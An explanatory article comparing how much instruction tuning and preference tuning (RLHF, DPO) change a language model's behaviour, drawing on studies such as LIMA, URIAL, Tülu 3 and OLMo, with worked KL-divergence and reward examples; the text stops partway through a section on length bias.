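# How much instruction tuning and preference tuning each change a language model's behaviour

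## The three models being compared and what "size" means

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to continue documents of every kind, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training, called post-training, usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. In preference tuning, which comes next, the model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another.

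The process leaves three models to compare: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and the preference-tuned model. The first change is the difference in behaviour between the base and instruction-tuned models, and the second is the difference between the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models. Practitioners often describe the first change as large and the second as a refinement. Measurements do not always support this description, partly because "size" can mean several things.

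### The stages of training

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model assigns every entry a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of picks, so a shift in probability at an early token can change all the text that follows.

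Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in a very large body of text. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the opening slides of a course on post-training, gives the usual amount as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which completes text. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

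Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gets there with the same objective and different data. The developers collect pairs of an instruction x and an example answer y, and minimise the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the instruction:

L = − Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer, and p is the probability the model gives it after the instruction and the earlier tokens of the answer. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Training lowers this loss across the whole collection of examples. The instruction's tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask. Every token in an answer has equal weight, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning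 for LLM Post-Training*, and the loss does not measure whether one good answer is better than another.

One reason to add preference tuning after instruction tuning is that tone, politeness or harmlessness rarely comes down to a single correct response, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Preference tuning uses such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities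 the model assigned before this stage.

Developers choose the penalty's strength, and so decide beforehand how strongly training will discourage a large second change. The SFT loss has no matching term that keeps the model near the base.

Recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, such as a final answer in mathematics or whether the model's code passes a test. RLVR doesn't use preference judgements, so its effects should be considered separately. The stages also don't have to follow the usual order. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR directly to a base model for one branch of their model family.

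### The common claim, and who makes it

The claim is that instruction tuning makes a large change in format, from continuing documents to answering, and that preference tuning then makes a small change in the quality of the answers.

Textbooks and surveys divide the work this way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits instruction tuning with the basic ability to respond reliably in a question-answer format, and RLHF with turning those answers into the warm and engaging ones that users now expect. Barolo says that SFT teaches a model how to respond but not which responses are better.

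The evidence for the sizes is weaker. Lambert's textbook credits preference tuning with "a smaller bump in capabilities", but a model's behaviour can change more than its capabilities do. It can gain little on a mathematics test and still write very differently. Lambert also reports in his slides that RLHF had a reputation for making only minor contributions to the final model. He connects this reputation with a 2023 paper, *LIMA*, which argued that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches them which formats to use. But *LIMA*'s claim compares pretraining with all later training, so it doesn't show how the later stages compare with one another.

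Lambert rejects post-training's reputation as superficial. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its developers revised its post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. This is a good argument against that reputation, but it doesn't show how much each stage of post-training contributed, since the revision could have improved any of them.

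Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, doubt that a training stage's name determines its effect. In their view, SFT may enable behaviour that the model could not reliably produce before, or it may only change how often the model does things it already did. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons usually does the latter. If they are right, the common claim may hold for one training recipe and fail for another, depending on what the example answers contain and what the base model could already do.

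### Four choices behind a size

Measuring the size of either change requires choosing a metric, a set of prompts, a way of running the base model, and the points where each stage begins and ends.

Measures range from the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to the distance between two sets of next-token probabilities. For the latter, researchers mostly use KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

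D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

Suppose a model has just written a correct sentence, and the next token either ends the answer or continues it. Suppose also that the base model ends it with probability 0.1, the instruction-tuned model with 0.5 and the preference-tuned model with 0.9, so each stage moves the probability by 0.4. With the later model of each pair as P, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats for the first change and 0.37 for the second. With the earlier model as P, the two figures swap, and the second change is larger. The divergences of the two stages also don't add up to the divergence of the whole change. With the later model as P, the divergence between the base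 model and the preference-tuned one is 1.76 nats, double the sum for the two stages. Lambert warns in his slides that KL divergence is not a true metric, although people often call it a "KL distance". A comparison by KL divergence should therefore specify the direction. It should also specify whether the figure is for whole answers or an average token, because the divergence accumulates over a long answer.

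The prompts and the treatment of the base model can matter just as much. Suppose each reply to the question about the capital of France is scored as right or wrong. The bare base model continues with a question about Germany and scores zero, while the instruction-tuned model gets full marks. The first change, from base to instruction-tuned model, is then as large as this scoring allows. If three solved questions of the same kind are placed before the prompt, the base model becomes a prompted base model and will probably write "Paris" too, in which case the measured change disappears.

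A different prompt can have the same effect without any solved questions. Lambert's textbook gives Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and fragments of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained from the same base with instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, also names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. The measured effect of post-training on this example therefore depends on what is scored, since both models give the right name but only Tülu stops in a sensible place.

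The second change is no steadier. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, scored the 405-billion-parameter model after each stage of its post-training:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests, win rate) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
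| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Preference tuning raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 19.4 points and lowered the safety score by 2.2. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, since a win rate and a safety score are different quantities. But MMLU, PopQA and MATH all count correct answers, and the effect of preference tuning still varied across them, from a gain of 2.2 points to almost no change to a loss of 3.5. Whether preference tuning raises or lowers a score can therefore depend on the prompts alone. These figures don't show the effect of instruction tuning because they include no score for the base model.

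The fourth choice is where one stage stops and the next begins, which can affect how large each change appears. After the main pretraining, Olmo 3's base model went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The "base" checkpoint (the saved state of a model at a given point in training) therefore already contains some of what an older pipeline would have counted as the first change. Instruction tuning will tend to look smaller when measured from that checkpoint.

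Developers also choose settings that affect how much each stage changes the model. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports trying five DPO learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, of which 2 × 10⁻⁶ performed best. The size of the change DPO made to that model partly reflects this choice.

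Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly pretrained model into six branches and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which amounted to between 0.1% and 1% of the pretraining before them. All six branches then had identical instruction tuning, and afterwards scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability. Yet the same DPO update took them to very different endpoints, and so did the same update with a verifiable reward. This makes it hard to give a single figure for the second change, because its size depended on a small amount of pretraining data whose influence had not shown up in the benchmarks at the instruction-tuned checkpoint.

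### Why a few open model families carry most of the evidence

Comparing only a base model with a finished model shows the combined effect of instruction tuning, preference tuning and often RLVR, but not how much each contributed. Having the instruction-tuned checkpoint as well may not be enough to separate the later stages. In the MATH scores above, Tülu 3 405B gained 3.9 points between that checkpoint and the finished model. A reader without the checkpoint saved after DPO might credit preference tuning with the gain, but DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4.

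Most developers do not release all three models. Companies with proprietary models keep the weights private, and many open-weight releases include only the base and final models, or not even both. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model, has no released base model, so outsiders cannot determine, by any measure, how much instruction tuning changed it.

Three model families from the Allen Institute for AI fill much of the gap. Tülu 3 offers separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all built on publicly available Llama 3.1 base models. OLMo 2 follows the same three stages, and its report gives results for each. The institute also released the pretraining data and intermediate pretraining checkpoints for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

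Researchers can use this material to rerun a stage as well as inspect it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a treated model and a control that were post-trained on byte-identical data at every stage, with the control starting from a released OLMo 2 checkpoint. However, the same study notes that the institute's own logged SFT run for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 started from a checkpoint that is not public.

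Relying on these families narrows the comparison, because all three come from the same institute, share much of their training recipe, and use DPO for preference tuning. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, generates no new ones during training, whereas RLHF keeps sampling answers from the model as it changes. According to Lambert's slides, DPO achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance and reinforcement learning generally does better, though the evidence is mixed. If preference tuning changes Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 only slightly, that is therefore mainly a finding about DPO, and RLHF with a reward model may well change a model more.

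## What instruction tuning changes: from continuing a document to answering

### One request and two models

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first change with the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". An instruction-tuned model replies with the recipe, starting with something like "Tiramisu is made by". A base model may instead write "Give me a recipe for cake".

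*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four patterns in how base models respond to a question. The model may add more questions, repeat the question, add context to it, or answer it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

A base model continues a request as it would any other text. Nothing in the input shows that a person typed the request and is waiting for a reply, and the same sentence could appear on many kinds of page. In a list of sample requests, the next line is another request. Web pages often print their title in the header and again above the article, so the next line could also be the same question repeated. On a cooking forum, the person asking might add that she is cooking for eight and can't use raw eggs, and other members would then reply, though some would ramble or joke. Pretraining text includes pages of all these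 kinds, and the base model's output may resemble any of them.

Base models are also slow to stop. Hewitt's blog post, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, describes models that write a reasonable first sentence and then produce variations on it instead of concluding. Continuing past the answer also fits the training text, since comments and links to other recipes usually follow the recipe on a recipe page.

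### How the training works

Developers put each training example into a fixed format, called a chat template. The version that Hewitt and colleagues use has, in order, a start-of-text token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer and an end-of-sequence token. When someone later uses the model, software wraps the request in the same markers, and the model writes from the point where the answer should begin.

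The loss covers the answer and the end-of-sequence token but not the instruction. In the tiramisu example, any probability the model gives to "Give" right after the assistant's marker raises the loss, because it leaves less for "Tiramisu", the first word of the example answer. Over many examples, the assistant's marker becomes a reliable sign that an answer comes next. The wording of the markers hardly matters. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B, and the tuned model did almost as well.

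Including the end-of-sequence token in the loss trains the model to stop. Suppose a base model gives this token a probability of 5% at the end of every paragraph. It will then write 20 paragraphs on average. If training raises the probability to 80%, the average falls to 1.25.

Training also changes which kind of text is likely to follow a request. A simple way to picture this is to treat the model as a mixture of document types:

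p(answer | request) = Σₖ p(k | request) · p(answer | request, k)

Suppose a base model gives a 60% probability that a prompt comes from a list of requests, 30% from a forum post whose writer is still explaining what she wants, and 10% from a question-and-answer page. If a usable answer comes next on 90% of question-and-answer pages and never in the other two kinds of document, the model produces one 9% of the time. If instruction tuning raised the probability of a question-and-answer page to 95%, the model would produce a usable answer about 86% of the time, even if it still wrote each kind of document exactly as before. Real training may also change how it writes them.

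### Traces inside the network

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for the effects of instruction tuning inside the network. They compared LLaMA, a base model, with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model built on it, and also ran experiments on the Mistral family.

Wu and colleagues first estimated how much each prompt token influences each response token, measured as the drop in the response token's probability when the prompt token is missing. They approximated this drop with gradients and combined the results into a score that is higher when a word influences many parts of the response. Across three test sets, instruction words averaged between 1.13 and 1.56 in Vicuna and between 0.94 and 1.27 in LLaMA. When one prompt asked for the tone of an email, both models started by repeating the email, but only Vicuna then analysed its tone.

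Each model's score came from its own responses, which weakens the comparison. Within Vicuna, instruction words scored higher when the response followed the instruction (1.23 against 0.89 on one test set). Vicuna follows instructions more often than LLaMA, so part of the gap between their scores may only reflect how often each model follows instructions.

Comparing the weights avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues examined the attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to each other, and counted the word pairs that each head encoded for 45 instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify". In the first eight layers, an average of 66% of the heads whose count for a verb had changed encoded more pairs after tuning. The figure for common verbs in general was 50%, as expected if tuning were equally likely to raise or lower the count. The two groups of verbs did not differ significantly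 in the last eight layers.

The feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, changed less. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT label the main directions in these weights by the tasks they could serve. The share of directions suited to writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5% and the share suited to coding from 28.6% to 29.5%, while the share suited to translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. These shifts are small given how different the model's output looks. The study did not cover RLHF, so it can't show whether preference tuning would have changed the weights less.

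### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, a popular explanation for how a small adjustment could have such a visible effect was that later training mainly teaches a model which format to use. Zhou and colleagues put forward this view in *LIMA*, and it became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. They had obtained strong results by tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on about 1,000 examples, while Alpaca, another instruction-tuned model of that year, had used 52,000.

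*LIMA*'s result is better evidence about how many examples instruction tuning needs than about how much it changes behaviour, because a thousand examples can still cause a large change. The result also does not settle whether the model learned how to connect an instruction with a suitable answer or only what answers look like.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this by replacing every instruction in *LIMA*'s 1,030 training examples with an empty string and training on the answers alone. They also tried training on a single narrow task, and a method with no training. A language model compared the answers from each method with those of a model that had received ordinary instruction tuning on the full *LIMA* examples. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

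| Method | Llama-2-7B, win rate (%) | OLMo-7B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Training on answers alone | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Training on maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Training on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Training on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not tested |

Training on answers alone, without the instructions, recovered most of the effect of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether answers that restate the question had revealed the instructions. Slightly under 10% of the answers began with a restatement, and removing the restatements barely changed the win rate.

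The base model could already match answers with instructions. Hewitt and colleagues gave it an instruction with two possible answers, the right one and one written for a different instruction. Llama-2-7B assigned the right answer a higher probability in 80.4% of cases before tuning and 77.4% after. The base model struggled to answer because it gave other text, such as more questions, a higher probability than either answer.

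*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same design and removes the user's marker along with the instruction. Neither appears during tuning, so any ability to use them at test time must come from pretraining.

Models trained on narrow tasks, such as writing poems or solving maths problems, gave ordinary replies to ordinary requests. This is harder to explain, since a poem is the wrong form for most answers. The maths model often added the four hash marks and final number that end the solutions in its training data, but its replies otherwise read much like normal answers. The exception was the chess model, which answered almost everything with a chess game.

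The three rules show that a simple change can be enough. At each token, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probabilities by factors from the rules, then rescaled them to add up to one. The first rule makes stopping more likely as the answer grows by adding 15i/250 to the end-of-sequence token's score at position i, which gives a factor of about 20 at token 50 and about 400 at token 100. The second applies fixed factors to 15 tokens, mostly to discourage repeated formatting and refusals. The third divides the probability of every token already in the answer by about 4.5. Without the stopping rule, the win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%.

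With a win rate of 24.4%, the base model with the rules still loses about three times in four to a model trained on only 1,030 examples. The rules are enough to make a base model usually answer, but many of its answers are poor.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Whether instruction tuning is superficial depends partly on the training method. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of the weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA models differed from the base model mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, which suggests that LoRA mostly changed how they started an answer and the rest came from pretraining. Full fine-tuning changed token probabilities much more, and throughout the sentence.

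Full fine-tuning changed the models more than LoRA did, but LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000. The fully fine-tuned models' fabricated statements often contained words from similar training examples. These results support relying on knowledge from pretraining, but they are evidence against the claim that instruction tuning only ever changes format.

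*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from adjusting only its output layer, the final step that turns its internal state into scores for each token. Adjusting that layer was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but the model still fell short of the fully aligned model on maths word problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

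Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no good reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one layer can express. They propose to measure the information that an adaptation adds. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach the target:

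C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

A program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or a set of added weights, so prompting and fine-tuning can both be measured by program length. According to the hypothesis, many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the experiments give upper bounds.

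Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that.

These figures also bear on an objection that Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) raised. They argued that if pretraining already supplied the capability, a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, but on many tasks it takes much more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition should include the target score, since a model can need little information to reach a good score and far more to reach the best one. This reply preserves the hypothesis but makes it a matter of degree, and they name no program length below which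 an adaptation counts as superficial.

They also compared base models with post-trained ones. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed about 5 million bits to reach the best score they could get from it on GSM8K, and 25 million on IFEval, a test of instruction following. After post-training, adding more than 10,000 bits had little effect on the scores, because post-training had already produced the gains that the base model needed long programs to achieve. But the post-training data included training examples for both tests, which may explain part of this result, and the comparison covers all stages of post-training together.

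### Getting the change from a prompt

If so little information is needed, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues tried this with URIAL, which places the same text before every request and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The 1,011-token text contains a system prompt describing a helpful, polite and honest assistant, followed by three example requests with answers.

One example is a question about types of renewable energy, another is about how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a third is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wrote answers that open by engaging with the question, list numbered points where useful, and end with a short summary. The answer about the friend combines a refusal to help with the torture with sympathy and constructive suggestions.

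The evaluation used 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the other 200 for safety. The table gives the averages. The plain template marks where the request ends and the answer starts, but contains no examples.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL, three examples | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
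| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna, SFT); 4.47 (Llama-2-chat, SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (Mistral-Instruct, SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Llama-2-chat, SFT and RLHF) |

On Llama-2-7B, URIAL closed 92% of the gap between the plain template and Vicuna. On the two stronger base models, it scored higher than the developers' own tuned versions. The style of the examples mattered a lot: with ordinary examples and plain answers, Llama-2-7B reached only 3.18. The choice of requests mattered less, as Mistral-7B averaged almost the same, 4.64, with a different set of three.

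Later results for URIAL were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared base models using URIAL with their official instruction-tuned versions on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. On the first question, the base models were competitive but scored lower, except for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues had tested three base models, including these two, so their choice of models had made URIAL look stronger than it generally was. URIAL did much worse on the follow-up question, perhaps because its prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. Lin and colleagues had reported that URIAL could handle such conversations, but their evidence was a case study.

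Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing training with URIAL in every case. They expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

For single questions, prompting alone can produce much of the change from continuing a document to answering. This change in behaviour is large but easy to bring about. Comparing a tuned model against a base model prompted with URIAL measures only what training adds beyond a good prompt.

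URIAL is less useful for separating the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning. Lin and colleagues modelled the example answers in its prompt on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they attribute the lists in those models' replies to training on human feedback. The prompt therefore passes some effects of other models' preference tuning on to the base model. When URIAL matches Llama-2-chat, which had both instruction tuning and RLHF, it may be reproducing some effects of both.

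### Whether the distribution shifts much

An opposing view holds that the change from continuing a document to answering is small. A base model can already answer if the input looks like the start of a question-and-answer page, so following instructions is not a new ability. On this view, instruction tuning makes an answer a more likely continuation, so users no longer have to supply that context.

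The mixture of document types in the tiramisu example helps show what is right about this. If the share of question-and-answer pages rises from 10% to 95% and the other two types shrink in proportion, the KL divergence of the tuned model's distribution over document types from the base model's is 2.0 nats. The divergence over whole answers of any length can't be larger than that, because only the mixture has changed. For a 300-token answer, this is less than 0.01 nats per token, yet the share of usable answers rises from 9% to 86%.

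So a small shift in the distribution can be a large change for the person using the model. Someone who types a bare request and gets back a request for cake has not received an answer, even if a better prompt would have produced one. Both sides of this dispute can be right about the facts, because they disagree about whether to hold the input fixed or to give the base model its best prompt.

The mixture describes some cases of real training better than others. Lin and colleagues' token analysis supports it, since base and tuned models mostly agree on the next token once an answer is under way. Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA models also fit it fairly well. Their fully fine-tuned models do not, because the token probabilities changed throughout each sentence, which would not happen if the model had only selected a different kind of page.

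### Instruction data in pretraining

Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that instruction data was becoming common in pretraining, so Olmo 3 is not unusual in including it. Such data can make the effect of instruction tuning look smaller.

A model can have the abilities described above even if its developers didn't deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B in their experiments because its developers had not intentionally added any, while they couldn't be sure of this for Llama-2-7B. Training on answers alone worked equally well on both models, so ordinary web text, which includes forums and FAQs, was apparently enough.

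It is less clear how readily recent base models answer a bare question. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that a base model could follow instructions without any examples, given suitable decoding settings, which control how each token is picked from the probabilities. This would shrink the measured first change, but it doesn't show that instruction data was responsible. Some base model failures may come from how researchers run the models. For example, Hewitt and colleagues always took the most probable token, so an answer that was only slightly less probable than another question would never have appeared.

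To measure the effect of the data, researchers would have to pretrain two copies of a model that differ only in whether the last stage includes instructions and chats, then test both before and after the same instruction tuning. Lu and colleagues' experiment with six branches of one model shows that such a comparison is practical. Until someone runs it, the best safeguard is to start from an earlier checkpoint. In most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Olmo 3 from the end of its first pretraining stage, before midtraining.

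## What preference tuning changes inside the answer

After instruction tuning, a model usually answers the request, but some of its likely answers are curt, some are thorough and some are wrong. Preference tuning moves probability from some of these answers to others. The mathematics of this step helps explain why people call it a refinement and shows how the strength of the penalty affects the size of the change.

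### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of 2 points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The language model π then trains on the objective that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give for standard RLHF, which is to maximise

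E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_SFT)

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second is the penalty on KL divergence from the SFT model, and β sets its strength. If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best possible model would be

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its SFT probability and gains or loses according to its reward.

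Suppose someone asks how to remove a red wine stain, and the SFT model has three possible answers. Answer A is a single line, B gives the steps, and C gives the steps with a warning to test the fabric first. Their SFT probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the solution multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The table shows the result for this and other values of β.

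| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from SFT (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the model keeps some probability on A and B, although C has the highest reward. The penalty for each answer is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives 2 − 1.16 for C, 1 − 0.16 for B, and 0 + 0.84 for A, whose penalty is negative because its probability fell. All three results equal 0.84, so shifting more probability between the answers would not improve the total.

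A fourth possible answer starts with a question about what the fabric is. It also has a reward of 2, but the SFT model gives it a probability of only 0.0001. At β = 1 its probability roughly triples, to 0.0003, so users will still almost never see it. It would need a reward of about 10 to reach a probability of one half. Lowering β doesn't make it common either, because C has the same reward and started out 1,000 times as likely, and the formula preserves that ratio at every β. The best argument for calling preference tuning a refinement is that it mostly reweights answers that the SFT model already made likely.

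Any particular answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so it is better to think of A, B and C as kinds of answer. The same formula applies, using the average of exp(r/β) across each kind instead of a single value. A kind of answer that is common overall can therefore gain a lot of probability, even if the SFT model would almost never write any one example of it.

### Reaching the target by sampling or from pairs

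RLHF trains the model towards this target using answers sampled from the model itself, which puts rare answers at a second disadvantage. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, and training can't directly reinforce an answer that is never sampled.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that pretraining and SFT leave most of the probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes RLHF much more stable than reinforcement learning from a random start. The usual algorithm, PPO, has a clipping rule to block updates that would move the model too far at once. In their runs, the rule applied less than 5% of the time on average. Individual updates were therefore small, though thousands of them can still add up to a large change.

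DPO reaches the same target without sampling. Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the difference into the formula for people's choices gives a loss that needs only a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

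L = − ln σ( β · ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π_SFT(y⁺ | x)] − β · ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π_SFT(y⁻ | x)] )

with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In the wine example at β = 1, C's probability grows by a factor of 3.18 and A's shrinks to 0.43 of its former value. The logarithms are 1.16 and −0.84, which differ by 2, exactly the difference in reward. If judges prefer C to A 88% of the time, the average loss over their judgements is lowest at this point.

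This equivalence has limits in practice. If every judge prefers C, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets, so the size of the change depends on when training stops.

The DPO loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If training lowers the preferred answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected answer's from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The remaining probability, 0.75, is now on answers that nobody compared. DPO can therefore move a model towards answers that aren't in its training pairs, which is hard to call refinement.

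### The square-root relation

An early measurement seemed to show that RLHF changes a model only slightly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and tracked their KL divergence from the starting model. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

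Bai and colleagues explain the straight line between reward and the square root of the divergence by how each quantity responds to a small change in the model. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, before the model changes, so it grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change because the starting model has not been optimised for it. Reward should therefore follow the square root of the divergence as long as the change is small, and they took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF training stays in this range. They conjectured that within this range RLHF may focus a model on some of its existing behaviours without teaching it new skills.

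The wine example shows why a straight line is weak evidence of a small change. The gain in average reward divided by the square root of the divergence is 0.97 at β = 2, 0.99 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.5, so the relation is almost perfectly linear. Yet someone using the model would notice the change at β = 0.5, where the share of C has risen from 10% to 61% and A, once the most common answer, has nearly disappeared.

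Bai and colleagues also noted that the curves resemble those for rejection sampling, which means generating N answers and keeping the best k. Rejection sampling has a divergence of ln(N/k), which is 2.8 nats for the best of 16 answers. The divergence in their RLHF runs was typically below 100 nats. This is a loose limit, since reaching even 20 nats by rejection sampling would mean picking the best of about 485 million answers.

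Their starting model also differs from the SFT models in most pipelines. It was trained with context distillation, which teaches a model to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present, and not with instruction tuning on example answers. The divergence they measured is therefore not quite the change that preference tuning makes to an instruction-tuned model.

### Length, style and refusals

Preference tuning reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including features that the people comparing answers may not have cared about, of which length is the clearest example.

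*A Long Way to Go* (2023) separates the effect of length on reward from other effects. It groups the answers of the SFT model and the RLHF model into 20-token length ranges and compares rewards within each range. Suppose half of the SFT model's answers are short with a reward of 1, and half are long with a reward of 2. After RLHF, 10% are short with a reward of 1.1 and 90% are long with a reward of 2.1. The average reward rises from 1.5 to 2.0, but the reward for answers of the same length rises by only 0.1. The remaining 0.4, or 80% of the gain, comes from writing long answers more often.

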